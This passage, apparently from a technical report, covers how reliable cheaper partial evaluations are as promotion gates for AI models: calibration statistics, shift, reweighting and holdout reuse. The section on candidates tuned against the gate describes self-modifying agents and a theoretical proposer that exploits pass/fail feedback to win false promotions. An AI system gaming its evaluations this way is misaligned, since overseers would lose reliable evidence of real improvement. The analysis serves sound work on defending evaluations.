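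The stricter standard would require 149 calibration cycles, more than the 100 in the whole simulation. At $800 for each full evaluation, they would cost about $119,000 before the team saved anything.

Even a proven agreement rate of 98% would be an average over candidates. For a candidate one point from the threshold, the partial and full evaluations would still have only a 65% chance of agreeing. A team that sees a partial score close to the threshold has good reason to think that this candidate's chance of agreement is below average.

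A team can also use the binomial bound to measure wrong promotions directly, by counting only the cycles in which the full evaluation held the candidate. This takes much more data when most candidates are good. With scores around 0.90, the team would need about 1,600 cycles to see ten held candidates. If the partial evaluation also held all ten, the bound would show only that it catches more than 74% of the candidates the full evaluation would hold.

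### Runs that share a seed or a test slice

These calculations assume independent cycles, and experiments often break that assumption. The census experiment in TIMEGATE used the same three random seeds throughout. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the order of the data or which labels to corrupt. Runs with the same seed can share these choices, so the second run adds less information than a run with a new seed would.

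Dependence among the agreements can greatly reduce the lower bound on the agreement rate. If all 738 agreements in that experiment were independent, the bound would be 99.6%. If only the 246 runs were independent, it would be 98.8%. If all the runs with the same seed behaved as one, there would be three independent agreements, and the bound would drop to 37%. The right bound lies between these extremes and depends on how similar the runs are.

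A standard correction for grouped data divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation within groups. The 36 language model runs also used three seeds, which makes three groups of 12. They are equivalent to about 17 independent runs if the correlation is 0.1, and to between five and six if it is 0.5.

Testing the same runs at more thresholds doesn't add candidates. TIMEGATE's sweep of seven thresholds and four slice sizes contains 1,008 comparisons, of which 968 agree. These comparisons all come from the same 36 models and the same 872 sentences, so they aren't independent. If they were, they would show an agreement rate above about 95%. The sweep is good evidence about how agreement varies with the threshold for these models, but much weaker evidence about other models.

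Testing models on the same slice also makes their sampling errors dependent. In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling and colleagues calculate how much of the sampling error remains when many models answer the same random items. If the models' results have a correlation of r across items, the average error over M models has a standard deviation of σ√(r + (1 − r)/M), where σ is the standard deviation for one model. As M grows, this falls only to σ√r. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging over 36 models reduces the error by a factor of only 1.4, compared with six if each model had a separate sample.

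*HoloCosm* (2026), another study of smaller benchmarks, repeated the random selection ten times on each of three benchmarks and found that quality also varied substantially between draws.

With full scores around 0.90, decisions based on the slice that adds three points to every score would agree with the full evaluation about 99.4% of the time, so the team would very probably see ten agreements in ten calibration cycles. With full scores around 0.82, agreement would fall to about 80%, and every error would be a wrong promotion. Running more calibration cycles on candidates that score around 0.90 would do little to reveal this problem.

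A team can reduce this dependence by drawing a new random slice in each cycle. The errors then vary from cycle to cycle, so the agreement record reflects the sampling method instead of one lucky or unlucky slice. But partial scores from different cycles are harder to compare, because part of any change comes from the new items.

### When the true rate is close to the target

Even with independent cycles, the agreement rate may not be enough to show that a good partial evaluation is good. Single test scores have the same problem. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests whether language models score at least 95% on questions about Australian clinical policy. GPT-6 Astra Pro answered 127 of 137 questions correctly, or 92.7%. The confidence interval ran from 87.1% to 96.0%, which included 95%, so the verdict was undecided. The model would have failed with two fewer correct answers, and it needed at least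 136 to pass. If it continued to score 92.7%, the benchmark would need about 350 questions to show that the model was below 95%.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the same difficulty for certificates. It studies selective predictors, which are systems that answer only when they seem reliable enough. The paper uses "availability" for the chance that a limited amount of data will produce a certificate that the error rate among the answers is below a limit.

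To calculate availability, the team first finds the largest number of errors at which the exact binomial bound falls within the error limit α, given n examples and an allowed failure probability γ. Availability is the chance of seeing no more than that many errors at the system's true error rate. In simulations of 432 cases, the predicted chance differed from the observed frequency by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

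Suppose the limit is 10%, the allowed failure probability is 5%, and the true error rate is 5%. A team needs 179 examples to have an 80% chance of getting a certificate. If it wants separate certificates for 50 groups, such as different tools or types of patient, it must divide the failure probability among them and needs 450 examples per group. If the true error rate is 9%, it needs 13,407 per group.

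The required sample size depends much less on the number of groups than on how close the true error rate is to the limit. With a true error rate of 5%, going from 50 groups to 500 raises it only from 450 examples per group to 600. It grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and the limit, so halving the gap requires about four times as much data.

The same calculation applies to a calibration phase, with disagreements counted instead of errors. To have an 80% chance of showing that its agreement rate is above 90%, a team needs 179 cycles if the true rate is 95% and roughly 5,400 if it is 91%.

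High targets are even harder to verify. If the true agreement rate is 99%, a team has only a 22% chance of getting through 149 cycles without a disagreement, so most teams with a partial evaluation this good would fail the test for 98%. In the easier version of the running example, the true rate is about 98.3%, and a team would need more than 10,000 cycles to have an 80% chance of proving that it is above 98%.

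More data cannot help a system that misses the target. In one test by Priye and colleagues, a language model decided when to carry out calls to software tools. The certificate allowed all of the calls when the target precision was 70%, but almost none when it was 90%.

Priye and colleagues also require the team to fix the scoring rule, the groups and the order in which it tries cut-offs before it sees the certification data. For a promotion gate, the team would have to fix the slice size, the threshold and the definition of agreement before calibration. If it tried several slice sizes and kept the one with the highest agreement rate, the ordinary binomial bound would be too optimistic. The guarantee also applies only to the distribution that supplied the certification data. In Priye and colleagues' own tests under shift, precision sometimes fell well below the target.

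## How calibration goes stale

A shift can lower agreement by bringing candidates closer to the threshold or by making the partial evaluation's errors larger. In the running example, only the first happened, and agreement fell from about 98% to 83%. Other shifts change the errors too, sometimes by enough to reverse decisions on candidates ten points from the threshold.

### New kinds of candidate

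When the partial evaluation uses a random sample, a new kind of candidate affects agreement between the partial and full evaluations mainly through how far its score is from the threshold. Methods that learn from earlier models can also make larger errors when a candidate differs from those models.

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 11 methods of estimating a model's full benchmark score from 50 items, using item-by-item results for at least 84 models on each of 19 benchmarks. Each method had complete results for a group of source models but only 50 results for each target model. One simple method draws 50 random items and fits a regression to the source models to predict the full score from the results on those items. A more elaborate version repeats this 10,000 times and keeps the draw that predicts best in cross-validation.

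In the first experiment, a random 75% of the models were sources and the rest were targets, so the two groups were alike. The elaborate version's error was on average 42% lower than that of plain random sampling. In the second experiment, the sources were the lowest-scoring half of the models and the targets were the top 30%. The same method did worse than random sampling on all 19 benchmarks. The table gives average errors in percentage points for some of the methods.

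| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 samples with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Clustered items, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| GP-IRT, a model of item difficulty | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |

For stronger models, only one method still beat plain random sampling on average. It uses predictions from earlier models to adjust a random sample's mean.

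Extra items barely help the regressions, because most of their error comes from the fitted relationship rather than the sample. They use ridge regression, which pulls predictions towards the average of the source models. The predicted score for a much stronger model is therefore probably too low, though the paper doesn't report the direction of the errors, only their size. In an example using ImageNet, an image recognition test, Zhang and colleagues fitted the regression to models with less than 80% accuracy. It beat random sampling for targets similar to those models, but its predictions became much worse for targets above 80%.

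They also measured how similar each target was to the sources, by counting how often two models were both right or both wrong on an item and correcting for chance. For nearly every method except random sampling, less similar targets had larger errors.

Suppose a team uses such a regression as its partial evaluation and then moves to a much stronger base model. If the predictions are 11 points too low, a candidate that would score 0.88 on the full test has a predicted score of 0.77. That is below the fallback band of 0.78 to 0.82, so the gate holds the candidate without running the full test. The team would not see this problem in the agreement record, because the record comes from candidates similar to the ones in the regression.

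The paper's averages don't support its further conclusion that random sampling beats every other method if it gets twice as many items, even among similar models. The average error was 3.3 points with 100 random items, compared with 2.7 for the best method with 50. A fitted predictor can therefore save a team a lot of testing while its candidates stay similar, but it can fail badly after a large improvement.

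### A test with smaller errors

*ZipBench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller errors for stronger models. Its method needs complete results from only six models. It creates up to six artificial models by taking majority votes among the real ones, then uses all the results to describe each item with five numbers. It groups similar items, keeps one from each group, and weights it by the group's size.

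To test extrapolation, they sorted the available models by accuracy, built each small benchmark from a consecutive 75% of them, and tested it on the rest. The average error was 3.1 points, and it was 3.2 points when benchmarks built from weaker models were tested on stronger ones.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap:

- **Distance between the models.** Zhang and colleagues left out the models between the bottom half and the top 30%, so every target was well above the sources. In the ZipBench test, the stronger models started just above the range used for construction. That is closer to a series of small updates, while the experiment by Zhang and colleagues is closer to a change of base model.
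- **Number of items.** Zhang and colleagues used 50 items in their main experiment. Most of the main analyses in *ZipBench* keep a tenth of each benchmark, which would be about 130 items for GSM8K and 1,400 for MMLU.
- **Type of estimate.** ZipBench calculates a weighted average of the candidate's own results. It has no regression that could pull a strong candidate's score towards those of weaker models.
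- **Comparison.** Zhang and colleagues compared every method with random sampling. The extrapolation test for ZipBench compared it only with other methods that select items.

If the test also kept a tenth of the items, a random sample of GSM8K would have an average error of about 3.0 points for a model scoring 70%, which is no worse than ZipBench's overall result. The same calculation gives 0.9 points on MMLU. Because the comparison is missing, it is unclear whether ZipBench improves on random sampling for stronger models.

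The results also conflict less than the headline figures suggest. In the ZipBench test, a competing method that learns a linear predictor had an average error of 27.6 points on stronger models, while tinyBenchmarks, which introduced GP-IRT, had an error of 3.9 points. Both studies therefore found that some fitted predictors have large errors and that methods based on item difficulty remain more accurate.

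Huang and colleagues also varied the range of models used to build the small benchmarks. On seven benchmarks, errors were smallest and most stable when the models' rescaled accuracies ranged from 0.25 to 0.85. Narrower ranges gave worse results because models of similar strength tend to pass and fail the same items, so their scores provide little information about how the items differ. A team whose earlier candidates were all small updates of one model has only a narrow range of accuracies to work with.

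A test that follows release dates comes closer to what a team faces. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* predicted the benchmark scores of 27 models, using only models released before each one. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score for the new model, 4.8 with five, and 2.6 with ten.

However, these medians count the known scores as predictions with no error. For a model with 25 scores, ten known, the median is only the third-smallest error among the 15 real predictions, so the typical error of a real prediction must be larger than 2.6 points. The paper also warns that its recommended set of benchmarks suits one snapshot of the data and that users should select it again when the data change.

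### Predictors trained on past agent runs

Shi and colleagues trained EarlyEval, their system for ending an agent's task early, on more than 21,000 completed runs from three benchmarks. One predictor detects signs of success and another detects signs of failure, using features such as repeated actions, error messages and the time of the first edit. A task stops when either predictor's confidence is high enough. For each test, the researchers left one agent out of the training data and then tested the predictors on that agent.

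At the recommended settings, EarlyEval saved 13% to 26% of the agents' steps with 89% to 97% accuracy. Lowering the required confidence saves more steps but distorts the scores more. On SWE-bench Verified, lowering it from 0.95 to 0.75 increased the share of steps saved from 26% to 63%, and the average change in an agent's success rate grew from 1.1 to 4.1 points.

The predictors were less accurate with new harnesses than with new models. On TerminalBench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the researchers removed either every run with the test agent's model or every run with its harness. At a confidence requirement of 0.85, predictions of success were right 82% of the time for an unfamiliar model and 69% for an unfamiliar harness. A harness determines the order and rhythm of an agent's actions, which supply many of the signals the predictors use.

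The remaining errors also tend to go in one direction. For the rankings on TerminalBench and on Toolathlon, a test of tool use, the researchers used only the failure predictor. It can only turn successes into failures, so it can only lower an agent's score. When the test agent's model was missing from the training data, the 37 agents on TerminalBench lost an average of 2.0 points, and one strong agent lost 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, where the researchers used both predictors, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points, but one leading model lost 1.4. A team therefore can't correct every score by adding the same amount.

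A bias of one or two points changes the gate decision only for candidates near the threshold, as with the easy slice that added three points to every score. A partial evaluation that always scores candidates two points too low wrongly holds every candidate whose full score is at least 0.80 and below 0.82. In the running example, such candidates make up 1.7% of the total when full scores average 0.90, but 19% when the average is 0.82.

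Shi and colleagues recommend EarlyEval for comparing versions during development but advise running agents to completion for final scores. They also note that EarlyEval needs finished runs on the same benchmark, so it can't be used on a new one.

### A new harness or new settings

Changing the harness can change an agent's score even when the model and tasks stay the same. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models on the same 15 customer-service tasks with four harnesses. GPT-4o's score ranged from 0.40 to 0.67, a difference of four tasks. With so few tasks, some of this difference may be chance. When one run was repeated with an identical setup, two tasks changed from failure to success, raising the score from 0.73 to 0.87.

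*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured whether different harnesses rank the same models in a similar order. Reliability was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, although the second estimate is very uncertain, ranging from almost zero to 0.58. The paper also found that a harness can change which tasks an agent solves without improving the agent overall. The score on a chosen subset of tasks may then rise or fall while the full score stays the same, because the old results no longer show which tasks agents tend to solve or fail together.

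Rankings can survive such a change when gate decisions do not. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* describes the relationship between an agent's subset score x under old harnesses and its full score y under a new one as

y ≈ αx + β

where α is the scale and β is a constant. If α is positive and the remaining errors are small, the agents stay in the same order. A gate with a fixed threshold also needs α to be close to 1 and β close to 0. Suppose α is 1 and β is −0.05. A candidate with a subset score of 0.83 then has a full score of 0.78, so a partial evaluation with the old threshold of 0.80 wrongly promotes it. The team could raise the threshold for the subset to 0.85, but to learn α and β it would first have to run some full evaluations with the new harness.

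Settings that seem purely technical can have similar effects. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) studied conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The method uses labelled examples to find a cut-off so that the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate, here 90%. They varied only the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probability across answers, and the quantization, the numerical precision of the model. They tested the 12 resulting configurations on eight small language models and four benchmarks.

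In one comparison, the models answered MMLU-Pro questions with four-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. The sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the cut-off came from the same configuration, but only 63.9% on average, and 50.8% at worst, when it came from a different one, even though the models and questions were the same. A lower temperature concentrates probability on a model's first choice, so a right answer in second place can drop below the old cut-off. Effects varied by model and dataset, and some mismatches produced sets that contained the right answer more often than intended.

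Teams can make the same mistake with a promotion gate. If they fit the relationship between partial and full scores at one temperature and later change the temperature of the partial evaluation, the relationship may no longer hold. One remedy Doula and Mühlhäuser tested is to find a cut-off for each configuration and use the most cautious one. This protects against every configuration on the list but makes the answer sets larger. A team could do the equivalent for a gate by calibrating each configuration separately and relying on the lowest agreement rate, but this would multiply the number of full evaluations.

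### New items and outdated answers

If a team updates the full test but not the subset, the two evaluations start to measure different things. Suppose the team replaces 500 of the 2,000 items with harder ones. A candidate scores 0.85 on the 1,500 old items and 0.61 on the new ones, so its full score is 0.79 and the full evaluation holds it. The candidate still scores about 0.85 on the old subset, so the partial evaluation promotes it.

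An agreement rate can't reveal the opposite problem, where the team should have updated the full test but didn't. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that a considerable portion of the items in five widely used tests of factual knowledge were out of date. Its experiments mainly used open models from a few families and left out larger and reasoning models, so the effect on today's leading models is uncertain. But an outdated answer key can penalize any model that gives the current answer.

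Suppose 80 of the 2,000 items have outdated answers. One candidate answers 1,640 items correctly, including these 80, but the test marks the 80 as wrong, so its score is 0.78 instead of 0.82. Another candidate answers only 1,560 items correctly but gives the outdated answers to the 80, so its score is 0.82 instead of 0.78. The full evaluation therefore promotes the worse candidate and holds the better one.

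A random sample of 200 items contains about eight outdated ones, so its expected scores are also 0.78 and 0.82. When the partial evaluation leads to the same decisions as the full test, M is 1 for both candidates, and both decisions are wrong. A larger sample makes agreement with the wrong decision more likely. Audits can't reveal the problem because they compare the partial evaluation with the same outdated test. To discover it, the team needs evidence from outside the test, such as newly checked answers or results from real users.

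### How far agreement can fall

A team that can limit how much its conditions have changed can also limit the loss of agreement. The total variation distance measures how different two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If conditions fall into separate types, it is half the sum of the differences in their shares:

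TV = ½ Σ |old share − new share|

Agreement is itself an event, so its probability can't change by more than this distance:

new agreement rate ≥ old agreement rate − TV

Suppose 90% of the candidates during calibration were small updates and 10% used a new base model. Later, the split is 60% to 40%, while the candidates within each type have changed little. The total variation distance between the two mixes is half of 0.30 + 0.30, or 0.30, so an agreement rate of 98% could fall to 68% at worst.

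The actual drop in agreement is usually smaller than the bound. If the evaluations agree on 99% of small updates and 89% of new base models, the overall rate falls from 98% to 95%. The bound covers the worst case, in which the evaluations disagree on every added candidate and agreed on every candidate it replaced.

In the running example, the distance between scores centred on 0.90 and scores centred on 0.82 is about 0.68. With that distance, the bound allows agreement to fall from 98% to 30%, though agreement actually falls to 83%. To guarantee that agreement stays at 95% or above when it starts at 98%, the team would need a distance of no more than 0.03. It would also need to know the original agreement rate. Ten agreements in ten cycles show only that this rate was above 74%, so even a distance of 0.10 would guarantee only 64% agreement.

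The conditions in this calculation must include everything that affects agreement, such as the candidates, items, judge and harness. If the team replaces the judge, every new cycle differs from every old one, so the distance is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The team could instead compare the old and new distributions of partial and full scores, which might be closer together. But that requires new full evaluations, and the team could compute the agreement rate directly from those.

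A few cycles are not enough to estimate the distance. Suppose candidates fall into five equally common types and nothing changes. Two groups of ten cycles will still contain different shares of each type by chance, and the calculated distance between them will average about 0.35. With more types, this false distance grows. If the team compares exact scores, two small groups may have no values in common, in which case the calculated distance is 1 even without a shift.

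A small sample can also miss a real shift. If none of ten new candidates is of a particular new type, that type could still make up as much as 26% of future candidates, by the binomial bound. The distance could then be 0.26 or more. A team can use the bound based on this distance only if it has some other reason to believe the distance is small, such as control over which candidates enter the gate.

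### What reweighting can repair

If the team knows how the mix of cases has changed, it can reweight the old results, giving each a weight equal to the new share of its type divided by the old share. In the example with two types of candidate, each small update gets a weight of 0.60/0.90, or about 0.67, and each new base model gets 0.40/0.10, or 4. The agreement rates are 99% for small updates and 89% for new base models, so the weighted average of the old results is 95%, the correct rate for the new mix.

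Reweighting the old data by type works only if the agreement rate within each type has stayed the same and the old data contain every type. It also makes the estimate less certain. In ten calibration cycles with nine small updates and one new base model, the base model would carry 40% of the weight. If the evaluations agreed in the other nine cycles, the estimated agreement rate would be 100% if they also agreed on the base model and 60% if they did not. By a standard measure, the ten weighted cycles hold as much information as five equally weighted ones.

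Priye and colleagues tested reweighting on selective predictors, which can decline to answer. The predictors sorted requests to a virtual assistant by purpose, with a target of at least 90% correct answers. About 6% of the requests in the original evaluation data were out of scope, meaning they matched none of the listed purposes. When the researchers raised that share to 30%, a predictor with the old calibration was right only 75.3% of the time.

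Reweighting with the exact shares raised accuracy to 93.5%, but the system answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated weights, it answered 68.7% of requests and was right 86.7% of the time, which missed the target. Reweighting can therefore correct for a known change in the mix, but an estimate of the change may not be accurate enough.

Reweighting can't correct for a change in outcomes for the same inputs. Suppose an update makes the AI judge in the partial evaluation stricter, while the candidates and items stay the same. The share of each type is unchanged, so every weight is 1 and the estimated agreement rate doesn't change, even though the true rate may have fallen sharply. To measure the true rate, the team needs fresh labels, which for a gate come from running both evaluations in new cycles.

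Priye and colleagues simulated this kind of shift by turning some confident right answers into errors. At 5% severity, calibration on fresh labels brought the share of right answers to 91.3%, but the system answered only 51.7% of requests. At 10%, it could not meet the target in any repetition and answered no requests. Calibration on fresh labels can thus show that the old system is no longer good enough at any useful coverage.

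They also tested a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and looked for a shift at 40 checkpoints. At 2.5% severity, it detected the shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. A promotion gate collects evidence about agreement far more slowly. With one audit every ten cycles, a team would need 20,000 cycles to make 2,000 comparisons.

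## Candidates tuned against the gate

Distribution shift can come from outside the gate, through new base models, harnesses or test items, but the gate can also cause it. If a team uses the same partial test in every cycle, it keeps the candidates that do well on those items and builds the next candidates from them. The partial score then tends to rise even if the full score doesn't.

Suppose a team tries 20 candidates on the same 200-item slice, and each would score 0.78 on the full test. The gate requires 0.80, so it should hold all of them. With a standard error of 0.027, each has about a 23% chance of reaching 0.80 on the slice. If their sampling errors were independent, at least one would pass more than 99% of the time, and the highest of the 20 scores would average about 0.83. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the highest score would still average about 0.816. The team gains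 nothing by promoting the top scorer, because that candidate would still score 0.78 on the full test.

On a new slice, the winner's score would probably fall back towards 0.78. On the old slice it stays high, and if the next candidate is a small update to the winner, it keeps most of the winner's right answers and starts with the same advantage. The team would see little sign of this during the calibration phase, when it has full scores to act on and little reason to select candidates by their slice scores.

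*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that a score can be raised without any real skill. Its attack submits random answers to a set of yes-or-no questions many times, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The combined answers do better than chance on the questions used for scoring, but remain at chance on all others. On a slice of 200 such questions, 100 random submissions would bring the score to roughly 65%. The attack requires only whether each submission reached 50%, so a gate that reports only pass or fail would reveal enough.

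### A proposer that sees only decisions

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study this problem for AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that score well on a fixed benchmark. They call a promotion false if the new version is no better than the old one on the whole population of tasks. False promotions can occur because the gate picks the best of several candidates, because it runs many tests, or because later candidates depend on earlier results from the same items. Using fresh items in every round would remove only the dependence on earlier results.

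The paper models a threshold gate mathematically. Each task has a long list of coin flips. A system has a true quality and a set of quirks, each tied to one coin. A quirk raises the score on tasks where its coin shows heads and lowers it by the same amount where the coin shows tails. A quirk's effects cancel out over all possible tasks, but in a finite evaluation set some coins show heads more than half the time, and the matching quirks look like improvements.

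In each round, a proposer submits K candidates. The gate measures each candidate's average gain over the current system, in standard errors, and promotes the best if its gain exceeds √(2λ). The value of λ can depend on the round and on the number of earlier promotions. The proposer learns only which candidate the gate promoted, if any.

Without using even this feedback, the proposer can give every candidate one new quirk and no real improvement. After t rounds it has submitted tK candidates, and the luckiest appears to gain about √(2 ln(tK)) standard errors. To stop this strategy, λ must grow about as fast as ln(tK). With eight candidates in each of 200 rounds, the threshold must be about 3.8 standard errors.

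A cleverer proposer learns from which candidates are promoted. When the threshold is too high for a quirk to pass alone, the proposer adds a real improvement just large enough that the candidate passes only if the quirk happens to raise its score on the evaluation set. Each promoted candidate is a real improvement, but its promotion also shows the proposer that the quirk raises the score. After P promotions, the proposer submits a candidate that adds all P quirks again and improves nothing else. The apparent gain grows in proportion to P, while the noise grows only in proportion to √P. Ten quirks that each look like a gain of 3 standard errors therefore look like a gain of about 9.5 standard errors when combined.

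To prevent this, λ must grow about as fast as P ln(Kt/P). After ten promotions in the same 200 rounds, this rate corresponds to about 10 standard errors. If λ falls short of this rate by a fixed proportion, the chance of a false promotion approaches certainty as the numbers grow. Raising λ by a constant amount after each promotion is also not enough.

The theorem has several limits:

- It covers gates whose thresholds follow a rule set in advance, and its construction uses scores on a continuous scale, so it does not establish the same limit for every pass/fail test.
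- It describes what happens as the number of promotions grows and the evaluation set grows faster still.
- Its proposer knows the thresholds and can build quirks to order, which an ordinary training team cannot do.
- Its gate compares each candidate with the current system, whereas the running example uses a fixed score of 0.80.

This result shows that hiding scores cannot guarantee safety, but it does not predict how often a real team will promote a bad candidate. Sun and colleagues note that reusing benchmarks in practice often causes less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts.

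### False promotions in practice

Their own gate, REUSE, reports only its decisions and divides a 5% error allowance among all possible decision histories. If the evaluation set is a random sample that was not used in development, there is at least a 95% probability that every promotion in a run is a real improvement.

They tested it on a loop in which a small language model proposed changes to a program that classifies forest cover. Each run lasted 200 rounds, with up to eight candidates per round and one reused evaluation set. A separate set of 50,000 examples measured the true gains. The table gives totals from 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation examples.

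| Promotion rule | Promotions | False promotions | Average final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 390 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Significance test at 5% for each candidate | 193 | 4 | 6.45 |
| 5% divided among all 1,600 possible tests | 38 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 |

When promotion went to the highest-scoring candidate, nearly one promotion in five was false. In this experiment, the false promotions mostly wasted steps. The final system was still as good as the one produced with REUSE, and its total gain was overstated by only 0.43 points on the reused set.

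The experiment also provides little evidence about the harm from tuning in particular. Dividing the 5% among all tests ignores how later candidates depend on earlier results, yet it produced no false promotions. REUSE found more real improvements than that rule, probably in large part because it first screened candidates on separate development data. In ten further runs, REUSE used the evaluation set only 4.3 times on average. A variant that used the set in every round made only 30 promotions in 30 runs.

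REUSE would be hard to apply to a small slice. Suppose a gate tests one candidate per cycle on 200 items, and the candidate and the current model differ on 20 of them. In the tenth cycle, after two promotions, REUSE would reject even a candidate that won all 20. If the slice had 2,000 items and the models differed on 200, REUSE would pass a candidate with a measured gain of about 3.5 points.

### Over-promotion in Regimes

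*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) reports a failure in a loop that automatically repairs an AI agent. The agent answers questions about long chat histories from LongMemEval-S, a benchmark of 500 questions. A language model examines the agent's failures on 50 questions and writes a repair, usually an addition to the prompt. If the repair helps on those 50, the loop tests it on 100 other questions and promotes it unless accuracy falls. Every promotion decision in a run uses the same 100 questions.

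Four of the five runs gained between five and ten points. The fifth made six promotions but raised accuracy only from 0.78 to 0.79. The reported gains from its five prompt edits were 1, 7, 9, 0 and 1 points. Nakajima concludes that the loop kept promoting changes after the real gains had run out.

The paper describes each figure as a gain over the previous version. However, the last figure equals the whole run's gain over the original agent, including the number of answers that changed in each direction. The same is true of the other run with figures for each edit, so the figures may compare every version with the original. If they do, held-out accuracy in this run fell by nine points after the third edit, and the gate still promoted the fourth.

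If the required gain is zero, an edit with no real effect passes at least half the time. Nakajima proposes requiring a gain of about two points and stopping when the gains level off. Two points is still lenient. The last edit changed 13 answers, seven for the better and six for the worse, and an edit with no real effect that changes 13 answers gains at least two points about 29% of the time.

This run is mainly evidence of a lax threshold, because the score on the reused questions did not keep rising. Reuse casts more doubt on the successful runs. The best one went from 0.78 to 0.88 after four promotions, and the 100 questions used to decide those promotions were also used for the final score. The selection was fairly weak, since these checks rejected only two of the 16 candidates that reached them across all five runs. Still, measuring how much of the ten-point gain is real requires questions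 from outside the loop, and Nakajima proposes adding a third set for this purpose.

### Two remedies from 2015

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduced a reusable holdout, a test set that a team can consult many times through a program that limits what the answers reveal. The program, Thresholdout, compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the holdout. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomized margin, it returns the training score. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with added noise and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering once the budget runs out.

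The method works for a very large number of questions as long as few of them expose overfitting, but its proven guarantee requires a lot of data. For 100 questions, a budget of one that exposes overfitting, an error of at most five points and 95% confidence, the proof's formula requires more than five million holdout examples. The proof's constants are loose, so a smaller set may work in practice, but the guarantee would not cover it.

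The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for machine-learning competitions, publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score, so the team can't build on small gains that came from luck. With an ordinary leaderboard, the possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's grows only with a power of the logarithm of that number. The drawback is that teams get no feedback on small real improvements.

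Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions to a real competition. The ordinary leaderboard had hardly overfitted, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking. This fits the view that ordinary competitors do much less damage than deliberate attackers.

### What the practical remedies cost

A team can draw a new random sample in each cycle after the candidate is final, so that nobody can have tuned the candidate to that sample. The certificate in the next section also requires this. The sample need not be larger, but the team must run the current model again on the new sample to compare both versions on the same items. A candidate can also still pass by luck, since each one with a full score of 0.78 has a 23% chance of reaching 0.80 on the sample. If the team keeps drawing from the same 2,000 items, it can gradually overfit the full test, and the partial and full evaluations may then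 agree on a bad decision.

Hiding the scores slows the tuning. Dwork and colleagues point out that k bits of feedback can produce at most 2ᵏ histories, so a test can correct for every candidate that might result. Ten promote-or-hold decisions can produce 1,024 histories. To keep the chance of a wrong promotion at 5% in the next cycle, the margin in the running example would have to grow from 4.4 points to about 10.5. Ten exact scores on 200 items can produce about 10²³ histories, and by the same calculation even a perfect score would not justify a promotion. But without scores, engineers can't see why a candidate failed, so they need separate development data. Sun and colleagues gave their proposer 20,000 examples for this.

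Limiting the number of looks reduces both tuning and lucky passes. With independent errors, at least one of five candidates at 0.78 would pass 73% of the time, compared with 23% for a single candidate. The team again needs development data to choose which candidates get a look, and some good candidates will have to wait.

A reserved set lets the team check candidates on items the gate has never used, but it leaves fewer items for everyday decisions. The competition that Blum and Hardt replayed kept 8,400 of its 12,000 test items for the final ranking and used the other 3,600 for public scores. A smaller reserve gives a less precise score. With 500 items and a score near 0.80, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points. The reserve also becomes a less reliable check each time the team acts on its result.

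TIMEGATE uses fixed random slices, and Chakraborty and colleagues do not say whether a team should redraw them between cycles. If the team keeps the same slice, the protocol has none of these four protections, since it doesn't hide scores, limit the number of looks or reserve any items.

Its audits help somewhat, because a full evaluation includes 1,800 items outside the slice. Suppose tuning raises a candidate's slice score from 0.78 to 0.83 and changes nothing on the other items. Its full score rises only to 0.785, so an audit reveals a disagreement. If the slice score instead rises from 0.84 to 0.89, the full score becomes 0.845, the candidate passes both evaluations, and M stays at 1. In both cases, the team could find the five-point gap without further evaluation by comparing the slice score with the score on the other 1,800 items.

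## Certifying a decision from its own random sample

A new random sample drawn after the candidate is final protects the gate from tuning, and it can also certify the decision without any record of past agreement. Suppose a candidate in the running example gets 174 of 200 randomly chosen items right, a score of 0.87. The standard error is √(0.87 × 0.13 / 200) × 0.949, or about 0.0226. A 99% lower bound subtracts 2.326 standard errors, or about 0.053, which gives 0.817. The threshold is 0.80, so the team can promote the candidate.

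The bound doesn't depend on the type of candidate or on how earlier candidates behaved. If a candidate should just fail, with 1,599 right answers on the full test, fewer than 0.5% of all possible 200-item samples contain 174 or more of those right answers. This holds whichever 1,599 items the candidate gets right, so the bound applies to a new base model as well as a small update, and to a refreshed test as well as last month's. The approximate formula is slightly too generous close to its limit. It would certify a candidate with 171 right answers in the sample, but an exact count of the possible samples shows that the candidate needs 173.

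The 99% means that the rule promotes a candidate that should fail at most 1% of the time. It doesn't mean that any given promotion has a 99% chance of being correct. A team that tested 1,000 candidates just below the threshold and five good ones could promote about ten bad ones and at most five good ones.

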